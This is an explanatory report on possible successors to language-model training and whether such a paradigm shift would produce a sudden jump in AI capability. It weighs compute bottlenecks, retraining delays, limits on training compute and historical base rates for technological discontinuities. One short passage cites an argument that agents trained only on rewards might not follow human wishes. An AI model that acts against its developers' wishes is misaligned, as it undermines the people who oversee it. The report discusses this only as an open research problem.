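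Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is attempting the larger change. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, describes a "superlearner" that uses no pretraining and no imitation. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Its head of reinforcement learning, Junhyuk Oh, led the DeepMind search that discovered a new learning rule for games. The company will train on Nvidia's newest chips, according to Adshead (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. The superlearner is still a plan, and the closest measured results are in games and formal mathematics.

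Steven Byrnes expects future AI to resemble the game-playing program MuZero more than a language model, so he agrees with Silver and Sutton about where the technology is going. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he rejects their suggestion that developers broadly know how to make such agents follow human wishes. A system that learned only from rewards would not start with the roughly normal human values that language models pick up from text.

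### Sutton's OaK design

Sutton has a more specific design in mind, called OaK, in which an agent invents its own concepts and never stops learning. The abstract of his talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, describes a repeating cycle of five steps. A household robot shows how it might work:

1. The robot constructs a feature, such as "the door is open".
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature true.
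3. It learns a way of behaving, called an option, that opens doors.
4. It learns to predict what happens when it uses the option.
5. It plans with the option as a single step, without thinking about each movement of its arm.

The system builds more abstract features from those that prove useful, so a robot might go from opening doors to tidying rooms. Each weight also has its own learning speed, which the system adjusts from experience, so well-established knowledge could change slowly while new knowledge changes quickly.

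The argument for OaK is that people appear to build up abstractions as it would, without being given a list of them. Researchers have tested many of its parts separately, but the whole design remains unproven. Sutton's outline has no specific proposal for some steps, and others depend on solving continual learning.

### Learning after release without forgetting

OaK, Ineffable's superlearner and some world models are all meant to achieve continual learning, which means that a system keeps learning while in use and retains what it already knows. Ordinary neural networks are bad at this because new training changes the weights that store old skills, which can erase those skills (catastrophic forgetting). They also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new (loss of plasticity).

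Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured this loss of the ability to learn in a 2024 *Nature* study. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a far simpler network without hidden layers. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, kept the network able to learn by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units to random values.

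In July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed launched a company called Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiment supports a narrower claim, because it measured how well networks learned new tasks, not how well they remembered old ones.

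Sutton and Javed justify continual learning with the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is much more complex than any agent. No agent can therefore learn everything in advance, and it does better to keep adapting to its current situation. They also think that training on synthetic data is a mistake, because simulators are too simple. Results from 2026 are evidence against the strong form of this view, since models trained heavily on generated problems have made large advances in mathematics.

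BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and that the lab's "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts. Simple arithmetic makes that target more plausible. An Nvidia H100 uses about 700 watts to do 10^15 FLOP a second, so at the same efficiency 20 watts would allow about 3 × 10^13. A dense network of this size needs about 6 × 10^12 FLOP to learn from one data point, so it could learn from nearly five a second. A real chip would be far slower, because it would also have to read and rewrite a trillion weights for each data point.

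Other companies are working toward the same goal. Adaption Labs, which Sara Hooker co-founded, raised $50 million for models that adapt cheaply to the task at hand, and former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek founded Core Automation to work on continual learning (Fortune (2026)). The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience* describes agents that would build a model of one field while working in it. Early research includes a system, which LeCun helped develop, that corrects its predictions while planning if, for example, an object turns out to be lighter than expected (NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026)).

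### Programs instead of weights

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks that deep learning needs too many examples because it stores patterns instead of rules. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to combine deep learning with program synthesis, which means searching for a program that explains the examples. Out of all the programs that fit, the system prefers the one with the smallest

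total length = length of the program + length of the corrections it needs

A short program that fits every example has probably found the real rule, so a handful of examples can be enough.

Searching for the right program is difficult because 100 basic operations can form 10^20 ten-step programs, too many to try. If a neural network could narrow each step to three sensible options, about 59,000 programs would remain. Chollet hopes that deep learning can supply this kind of intuition while the program does the reasoning.

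Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* tests how far search can go without a neural network. Their 2026 program, AlexNot, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with 24.03% for the winner alone, though possibly on different puzzles. AlexNot's cost is remarkably low, but the best language models now score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot also relies on hand-written knowledge about shapes and patterns, and nobody knows how to write the equivalent for biology or business. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

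Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues for neuro-symbolic systems, which join neural networks to explicit rules or logic. The best evidence for this comes from mathematics. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a logical deduction program, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude also relied on a symbolic system to check its steps, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November 2026. These successes support Marcus's view that neural networks benefit from exact tools, but they also weaken the case for a new paradigm, because an ordinary language model can learn to use such tools.

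Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, expects a deeper combination of neural and symbolic methods to invent concepts that no language model could. His company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million and reported that its system had designed a strong, flexible, lightweight sheet modeled on a butterfly's wing. But Claude Opus 4.8 produced a similar design when two journalists at Transformer gave it the same problem, and scientists had published on such structures for decades. The claim that neuro-symbolic systems can invent new concepts therefore remains unproven.

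### Learning rules without backpropagation

Gradient descent requires calculating how each weight affects the final error. Backpropagation does this by running the network forward, storing the activity of every layer, and then sending the error back through the layers. Brains don't seem to have such a return path, and moving all the stored numbers on chips uses a lot of energy. A local learning rule instead changes each connection using only the signals at its two ends.

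Geoffrey Hinton proposed Forward-Forward, a simple alternative to backpropagation, in 2022. Each layer learns separately to be very active when it sees real data and quiet when it sees fake data. On handwritten digits it reached an error of about 1.4%, similar to backpropagation, but needed about three times as many passes through the data. Hinton thought it was unlikely to replace backpropagation unless power was scarce.

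In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next. During training, the network's output is fixed at the correct answer, and the layers in between settle until their prediction errors are as small as possible. Each connection then adjusts to reduce the remaining error next to it. Beren Millidge and colleagues showed in 2020 that, under certain conditions, these adjustments come very close to those of backpropagation. Deep networks were hard to train this way for years, until a 2025 method called μPC trained networks with up to 128 layers on simple image tasks.

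Equilibrium propagation, from Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio in 2017, uses a network whose connections run in both directions. The network first settles freely. The trainer then nudges the output slightly toward the correct answer and lets the network settle again. The weight between units i and j changes in proportion to

(1/β) [(s_i s_j after the nudge) − (s_i s_j before it)]

where s is a unit's activity and β is the strength of the nudge. For a very small nudge, this equals the gradient. In 2022 a version by Axel Laborieux and Friedemann Zenke matched backpropagation on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

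A learning rule that reproduces the gradient exactly can only produce the same model as backpropagation. Equilibrium propagation at its best is such a rule, and it would bring no compute-equivalent gain on ordinary chips, where it usually takes longer because the network needs many steps to settle. The hoped-for saving comes from special hardware that settles physically, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Predictive coding might offer more, because it matches backpropagation only under certain conditions. Yuhang Song and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks that settle before changing their weights learned faster and forgot less when examples arrived one at a time. Those networks were small, and nobody has shown the same advantage in a large language model.

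### Spiking and analog hardware

A spiking neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks the total away, and sends a pulse only when the total passes a threshold. Silent neurons use very little energy, which helps explain how a brain with 86 billion neurons runs on about 20 watts. Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 research machine built to run networks of spiking neurons, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses up to 2,600 watts.

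Spiking neurons fire abruptly at a threshold, which gives training no useful gradient, so developers usually substitute a smooth curve and apply backpropagation anyway. The largest spiking language model may be SpikingBrain, which researchers in China released in 2025 in versions with up to 76 billion weights. They converted a conventional model and continued its training with about 2% of the usual data, which was enough mainly because the original model was already trained. They used ordinary digital chips, so the energy saving from spikes remains an estimate.

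Analog chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. When the chip applies voltages, the current through each device equals voltage times conductance, and the currents add up on a shared wire. The chip therefore does a neural network's main calculation without moving the weights. In 2023 IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights across five such chips, which reached up to 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt. That is about nine times the H100's figure, though the operations are less precise. The researchers first trained the network on conventional machines, since analog devices are hard to adjust accurately millions of times.

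Genewein and colleagues list spiking neurons and analog computing among possible paradigm shifts that might bring breakthroughs in data or energy efficiency. The evidence so far concerns energy. Energy efficiency alone has attracted investors, and Unconventional AI, a start-up that designs analog and similar chips, raised $475 million in December 2025. Gains that need new chips would count as better hardware in a takeoff model, so they could not set off a software intelligence explosion.

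None of these results shows a compute-equivalent gain over training a language model in the usual way. They come from different tasks, or they begin with a conventional model, as SpikingBrain did.

| Proposal | Claimed advantage | Evidence | Largest scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Learns how the world works with little practice | Measured for simple robot tasks; a hope for general reasoning | About 1 billion weights and a million hours of video |
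| Learning from experience | Goes beyond human knowledge | Measured in games and formal proofs; a hope for open-ended work | 100 million self-generated proofs |
| OaK | Builds its own concepts and learns continually | A hope, with some parts tested separately | No complete system |
| Program synthesis | Learns rules from a few examples | Measured on puzzles at very low cost, with low scores | Grid puzzles |
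| Neuro-symbolic systems | Reason exactly and invent concepts | Exact reasoning measured in mathematics; inventing concepts is a hope | Frontier language models with proof checkers |
| Local learning rules | Use less energy and forget less | Accuracy measured on small image tasks; large energy savings are a hope | 128 layers on simple images |
| Spiking networks | Use less energy | Language ability measured; energy savings estimated | 76 billion weights, from a converted model |
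| Analog chips | Use less energy | Measured for running networks; a hope for training large ones | 45 million weights |

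## Would a better method cause a sudden jump, or would compute and engineering slow it?

Whether a learning method or architecture far better than today's would make AI's abilities jump depends partly on how long it takes to get from a first experiment to a finished system, because existing methods keep improving in the meantime. If a gain worth two years of progress took two years to put to use, AI would stay roughly on its old trend.

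### From the transformer paper to ChatGPT

Researchers try a new method in small models, then check whether its advantage holds in larger ones. Engineers rewrite the training software so that the method runs well on thousands of chips. The company then commits a cluster to a full training run, tunes the resulting model and releases it. ChatGPT was released 65 months after the first transformer paper.

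| Milestone | Date | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Google researchers publish the transformer after tests on eight chips | June 2017 | |
| OpenAI tests the design on general text with GPT-1 (117 million weights) | June 2018 | 12 |
| OpenAI scales it up with GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) | February 2019 | 8 |
| OpenAI describes GPT-3, a full-scale run (175 billion weights) | May 2020 | 15 |
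| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 30 |

Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, says that most of the five years between the transformer paper and ChatGPT went into scaling up. That fits the first 35 months well, since training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 8,000 times as much as all the experiments in the transformer paper. The next 30 months went largely into other engineering, such as learning to tune models on human feedback so that they follow instructions. A successor could reuse much of that work. Five years also overstates the wait for a first useful product, because Google was already using a transformer called BERT in its search engine by October 2019.

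Recent changes have spread faster. Moonshot AI described its hybrid architecture in October 2025 and released a model almost 60 times larger nine months later. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months after OpenAI introduced reasoning training in 2024. Both changes kept the transformer's basic training software, so a replacement for gradient descent would probably take longer.

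### How much compute does a discovery need?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining improvements in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could now do in about 11 hours at full speed. About half of the 36 improvements needed less total compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more computing power than eight H100s provide. Nine needed almost no FLOP because they make the same calculation run more efficiently, but engineers may still need many chips for a short time to test such changes.

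Barnett's figures cover only the experiments in the original papers, not failed attempts or later work showing that an improvement still helped in large models. The compute used to develop new improvements has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the computing power a dollar buys.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) concluded that the most valuable improvements need a lot of compute to develop and test. Josephson's team reviewed past model families and ran tests on a model with 165 million weights. Three improvements that help at any size brought a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, while the team credits the transformer with a gain of 10- to 50-fold at large scale. The team also cites multi-query attention, a way to save memory that brought little benefit when it was introduced in 2019 but became important as models grew.

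The transformer supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Its advantage widened with scale, but its inventors needed only eight chips to show that it beat the best translation systems of the time. Researchers can also test for a widening advantage by training a new method at several small sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did, though small runs cannot reliably show how large the advantage will become.

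Small tests can also overstate a method's benefits. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on software improvements that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". This is one reason companies use so much compute for experiments. According to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments.

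### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

If AI systems replace human researchers, labor will become abundant while compute stays scarce. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represented the relationship between the two with the formula

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research input, K is research compute, L is labor, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, extra labor can make up for missing compute. When σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits research, no matter how much labor there is.

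The effect of adding research labor depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. If labor grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed and the two have equal weight, research input grows about 35-fold when σ is 2.58 and not at all when σ is zero. The Davidson–Houlden model effectively sets σ to 1, which gives a 10-fold increase.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from staff numbers, wages, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58 when they defined K as total research compute, and −0.10 when they defined it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

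The two results differ because large experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. As the price of compute fell, companies bought more of it per researcher, which suggests that compute can replace people. But the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. That suggests they needed the experiments.

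Neither estimate is reliable. The data contain only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs. A wrong ratio would do no harm if it had stayed constant, but a changing one could invalidate both results. The evidence on compute bottlenecks is still mixed, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

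Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, describe how AI researchers could get around a shortage of compute by removing bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it as soon as the result is clear, and learning more from each one. They could also rely on small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of its compute. But those models followed a known scaling curve, and a new paradigm would not have one yet.

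Eth and Davidson also suggest that a shortage of compute could push AI toward a new paradigm. If compute stopped growing while AI labor multiplied, methods that rely on careful design might start to beat those that rely on large experiments. Developers might even design systems directly instead of training them. This would reverse a trend of several decades, but over those decades compute grew much faster than the number of researchers. To allow for fixed compute, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r, the returns to software R&D, from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

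### The three-month training run

Training a leading model from scratch takes about three months. In the median case of the Davidson–Houlden model, software doubles about eight times in that period, so a model could be badly out of date by the time its training finished.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated that retraining would make acceleration take only about 20% longer. The estimate assumes that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. Developers could then use a sixth doubling to halve the training time instead of training a smarter model. This would require spreading the shorter run across enough chips.

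Davidson's simulation gives a longer delay. If the first training run lasts 100 days, software reaches infinity in about 16 months, compared with 5 months without retraining. If it lasts 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time. The first calculation assumes that companies had already shortened their training runs as research sped up, whereas the simulation starts with long runs and fast research. The simulation better fits a surprise discovery, because companies would have had no reason to prepare for it.

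After the first run, the delays could shrink quickly. If each run takes a fraction k of the time the previous one took, the total time for any number of runs is at most T/(1 − k), where T is the length of the first run. If the first run takes two months, the limit is 8 months when k is 0.75 and 20 months when k is 0.9.

Companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it, for example with better tools or further tuning. This helps less with a new paradigm, because the old weights may not fit the new design. SpikingBrain is one exception, since its developers converted a conventional model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training runs would limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model that leaves out compute bottlenecks in both training and experiments.

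### Data centers that already exist

OpenAI took years to build up from the eight chips that trained the original transformer to the cluster that trained GPT-3. A new method would not need a similar buildup. Alexander argues that any leading company willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

A company might exceed its usual training compute by pausing its experiments. If experiments normally use 90% of its research compute, pausing all of them would give one training run up to ten times as much. The company would need fast connections between the chips and a willingness to stop almost all other research.

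Existing chips would also have to suit the method. Immature software alone made Olmo Hybrid run slower than the transformer. If a method with a 100-fold gain could use only a tenth as much of each chip's capacity as the transformer does, the practical gain would be 10-fold.

Alexander does not predict a jump. He expects companies to avoid the risk of a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out existing ideas, followed by a return to the old pace. That is plausible for a discovery that ends a stall, but a far better method that arrived while language models were still improving would put AI above the trend.

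AI is also speeding up the engineering. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Debugging would probably be even harder for a method with no established software and few published examples.

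Faster engineering shortens only part of the wait. If engineering takes 12 months and training takes 3, making engineering ten times faster cuts the total from 15 months to 4.2, because training still takes 3. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a similar limit on research as a whole. AI is likely to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as faster code for running a model, and less with architectures. Growth could therefore speed up for a while, then slow once progress depends on the parts of research that AI cannot speed up.

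### What scale-dependent gains mean when compute stays fixed

Whether a discovery causes a jump also depends on whether useful methods remain to be found at the current scale. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms explain why past gains from such algorithms could support either a lower or a higher forecast.

Using early figures from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that if compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 FLOP, better methods would have halved the compute needed for a given loss only about every 13 months, instead of every 8. The 13-month rate depends almost entirely on the transformer, so progress would be much slower without another discovery of that size.

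The argument for a higher forecast is that the past may be a poor guide. If different methods start to work at different scales, each increase in compute gives researchers new methods to find. If an intelligence explosion began when training runs used 10^32 FLOP, researchers might find many methods that do not work at 10^27. This would apply only if developers had built that much compute before the explosion began.

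Scale dependence also means that a late discovery can cause a larger jump. Forethought gives the example of a method that brings a threefold gain today and a 100-fold gain a few years later, when training runs are larger. Such a method also becomes easier to notice as scale grows. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

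### A 100-fold gain on an existing cluster

A company that runs 100,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed does about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Suppose it discovers a method that is 100 times more efficient at every scale, and its cluster stays the same size. If the trend is for effective compute to grow 10× a year, the 100-fold gain equals two years of progress. If the company takes T years to finish the new model, its lead over the trend is 2 − T years.

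In the fast case, AI agents finish the software and the larger tests in 45 days. A nine-day training run then gives the new model ten times the effective compute of the last one, a gain worth one year of progress. The company has this model 54 days after the discovery, so its lead is about 0.85 years. A full 90-day run then finishes on day 144 and extends the lead to about 1.6 years.

In the slow case, engineering takes two years because the first large run fails and the software needs rewriting. After the 90-day run, 2.25 years have passed and the model is three months behind trend.

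The delay matters less if the company also buys new chips at the usual rate, since the new method benefits from them too. The company then loses only the improvements it would have made to the old method, which account for about half of the growth in effective compute. The lead becomes about 1.8 years in the fast case and 0.9 years in the slow one. The slow case might not look like a jump, because the company could release several intermediate models during the two years.

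Even in the fast case, the lead is well below the five years by which the computer chess record beat its trend in 2007. Each further tenfold gain adds only one year, so a much larger discontinuity would require a much larger gain.

With a 100-fold gain, the company could match its best existing model by training a new one on about 1,000 chips for 90 days, which would give it a clear early sign of what it had found. Because it would need so few chips, the method would also be easy for rivals to copy if the idea leaked.

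The sign would be much fainter if the gain grew with scale. If the gain is 100-fold at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and grows with compute at the rate Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves imply for the transformer's gain over the LSTM, it would be about 20-fold at 10^24 FLOP and only 1.5-fold at 10^20. A small team might dismiss a gain that small as better tuning.

### Limits on training compute

Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit any training run to 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of the largest runs of 2025. Its drafters also want to restrict AI research, because they expect the compute needed for a given ability to fall threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the limit would match a 10^26 FLOP run in just over four years. If the compute needed instead halved every 13 months, this would take about seven years. Forethought concludes that if most gains depend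 on scale, a limit on training would work better than its supporters thought, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

A new method could make the limit ineffective much sooner. A constant 100-fold gain would let a legal run match a 10^26 FLOP run as soon as developers had the method working. Under the scale-dependent assumption, the gain at the limit would be only 20-fold, so a legal run would match one of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the training compute of GPT-4. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method could train on a single consumer graphics card, the limit would not restrict it, and regulators would have to monitor tiny clusters or the research itself.

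Limiting the compute for research would be difficult too. Barnett calculates that even a limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the 36 improvements. If recent trends continue, a typical improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP in total and about 1,000 H100s, so limits at that level could slow research. But a limit on each training run would still allow a company to do thousands of smaller experiments.

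Barnett and Josephson also disagree about export controls on chips. Barnett thinks rival countries already have enough hardware for current algorithmic research. Josephson expects controls to slow the discovery of the largest breakthroughs without stopping progress. The disagreement depends partly on how much compute it takes to confirm that a method works at large scale, which Barnett's estimates mostly leave out.

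*AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would increase the largest training runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this would work if the best methods depend on scale. At the growth rate in the example, an undiscovered method's advantage would grow almost 50-fold over that period, making the method increasingly hard for researchers to miss.

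A limit on training runs that left the chips in place would also make a jump possible if someone broke it. Under the scale-dependent assumption, the company with 100,000 H100s could go from a legal run with an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a 90-day run with 3 × 10^28. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or more than three years of progress at the recent rate.

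## How can the chance and size of a paradigm shift be estimated?

A new method could put one company a year or two ahead of the trend, but that matters for planning only if such a discovery is reasonably likely. Forecasters have estimated the chance from past jumps in other technologies, the time since the last AI breakthrough, surveys of experts, and early signs in current research. Their estimates differ widely, mostly because the forecasters are considering events of different sizes.

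### Jumps in older technologies

The best-known collection of past jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020. Its researchers gathered about 90 suggestions of sudden technological change, partly by offering a bounty, and examined 38 trends, such as the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They measured each new record with the formula

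size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ old yearly rate) − years since the last record

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. The longest span grew by about 3.8 meters a year from 1826 to 1929. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge added more than 500 meters, which was about 130 years of progress at the earlier rate in two years.

A study of 38 trends found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but many came from trends too sparse or irregular to extrapolate. Ten events clearly jumped more than a century ahead of an established trend. One was the first nuclear weapon, which was about 4,500 times as powerful per kilogram as TNT. Earlier explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half of TNT's power per kilogram to twice it. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one clear jump of more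 than a century, and such jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because AI Impacts (2019) looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and image recognition around AlexNet, had a jump of ten years.

The study's thresholds also fit AI badly because AI improves so quickly. If effective compute grows 10× a year, a jump worth ten years of progress requires a 10-billion-fold gain. That is almost all of the 11 orders of magnitude that remain before effective limits in Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, and a hundred-year jump would be impossible. The transformer's estimated 77-fold gain, worth about three years of growth in training compute, would have fallen short of the ten-year threshold. The rarity of century-long jumps is therefore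 weak evidence of how often AI will see another advance the size of the transformer.

The study is more useful for showing how jumps happen. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts rose by about 0.4 degrees a year until a new ceramic tripled the record in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a successor to deep learning could bring both a jump and faster progress after it.

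Some jumps came from gradual progress that nobody could use at first. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' 1903 airplane would have been about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds if it could have crossed the Atlantic. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. A learning method that works poorly below a certain scale could surprise people in the same way.

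The chance of a jump also depends on what is measured. Trends in single product features, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for other trends. By analogy, a jump on one AI benchmark is much more likely than a jump in AI's overall usefulness. Christiano's argument from heavily funded fields implies that jumps should be rarer where people invest more effort, but Grace left that question open.

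### A less selective sample

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were not looking for jumps. Sempere read briefly about each one, judged that 12 (24%) had a big jump, and assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' strictest test, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. As a small check, a commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study reported that the group had investigated eight of the 50 technologies and found large, clear jumps in three.

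Excluding printing, the first jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. That implies a yearly chance of about 1% for technologies that jump at all, and 0.1% for a randomly chosen technology. For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a jump ever happening to 30%, and the yearly chance if one does happen to 2%, which gives a 5.5% chance within ten years. Sempere admits that this adjustment had no formal basis. It rested partly on the idea that GPT-3 might have been a jump, and commenters replied that GPT-3 had followed a known scaling law. Sempere also notes that the estimates may apply only while humans do the research.

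One commenter objected to making such estimates at all, arguing that what matters is whether a change happens faster than the people it affects can adapt. Ships may have improved gradually for European shipbuilders but still appeared suddenly in Japan. Similarly, a company that kept a new AI method secret could see steady progress while everyone else saw a jump.

### Waiting for the next transformer

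In a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years. Modern deep learning is 16 years old, so an advance on that scale should come in about 16 more years.

To derive the rule, suppose that today is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. If t years have passed and x remain, the share of the gap already behind us is t/(t + x), and this share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. It follows that

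chance of a breakthrough within x years = x/(t + x)

The chance is 50% when x equals t and 25% when x is a third of t.

| Chance of a breakthrough | As big as the transformer (t = 9) | As big as deep learning (t = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |

Alexander's figures of three and five years are therefore correct under the rule. The short end depends little on the exact formula. If breakthroughs arrived at a constant average rate with the same nine-year median, the 25% point would be 3.7 years instead of three. The long end changes more, with the 75% point falling from 27 years to 18.

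The answer depends much more on which event we count from. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length, and counting from then gives a 25% chance of a shift within only eight months. The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is also doubtful, since the transformer's success is part of the reason people are asking about a successor now.

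### Do more researchers keep breakthroughs on schedule?

Breakthroughs may get harder to find, but Alexander argues that growing fields add enough researchers to keep the time between breakthroughs roughly constant. He expects the AI field's faster growth to shorten that time, which would make the Lindy's law estimate an upper bound on the wait for the next breakthrough.

The model behind the returns to software R&D (r) partly supports this. If cumulative research effort doubles at regular intervals, software doubles r times in each interval, so progress is steady even when r is below 1. But if the amount of research done each year stopped rising, each doubling of cumulative effort would take about twice as long as the last, and the gaps between breakthroughs would lengthen.

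Estimates of r mix large and small advances, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that the data behind them are weak. For example, counts of research papers miss ideas from other fields. The intervals between landmarks also vary. Alexander's list has 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning, and seven between deep learning and the transformer. The shorter gap could mean that extra researchers more than made up for the difficulty of finding the next advance, but two gaps are too few to tell.

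AI systems that do research could greatly shorten the wait for a breakthrough. In the median case of the Davidson–Houlden model, software at first improves eight times as fast once AI takes over research. If breakthroughs sped up equally, Alexander's three-year wait would shrink to about four and a half months. Today's agents are much better at raising a score than at choosing a research direction, so breakthroughs would probably speed up less than routine improvements.

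### What experts expect

The most quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In AAAI (2025), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the survey had 475 participants, 67% of them academics. Participants chose which topics to answer, and only 31% completed the section on robotics and embodied AI, where AAAI warned of the resulting bias. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

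Company leaders were more optimistic. Fortune (2025) contrasted the survey with a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that general intelligence could arrive as early as 2026. Such forecasts help companies raise money, while academics usually have less access to the strongest models. The survey also predates the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026. Even if the majority was right, the question did not cover how far away the missing idea was or how much it would improve AI.

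In a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. To meet the survey's definition, AI would have to beat a top-tenth professional at almost all the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor.

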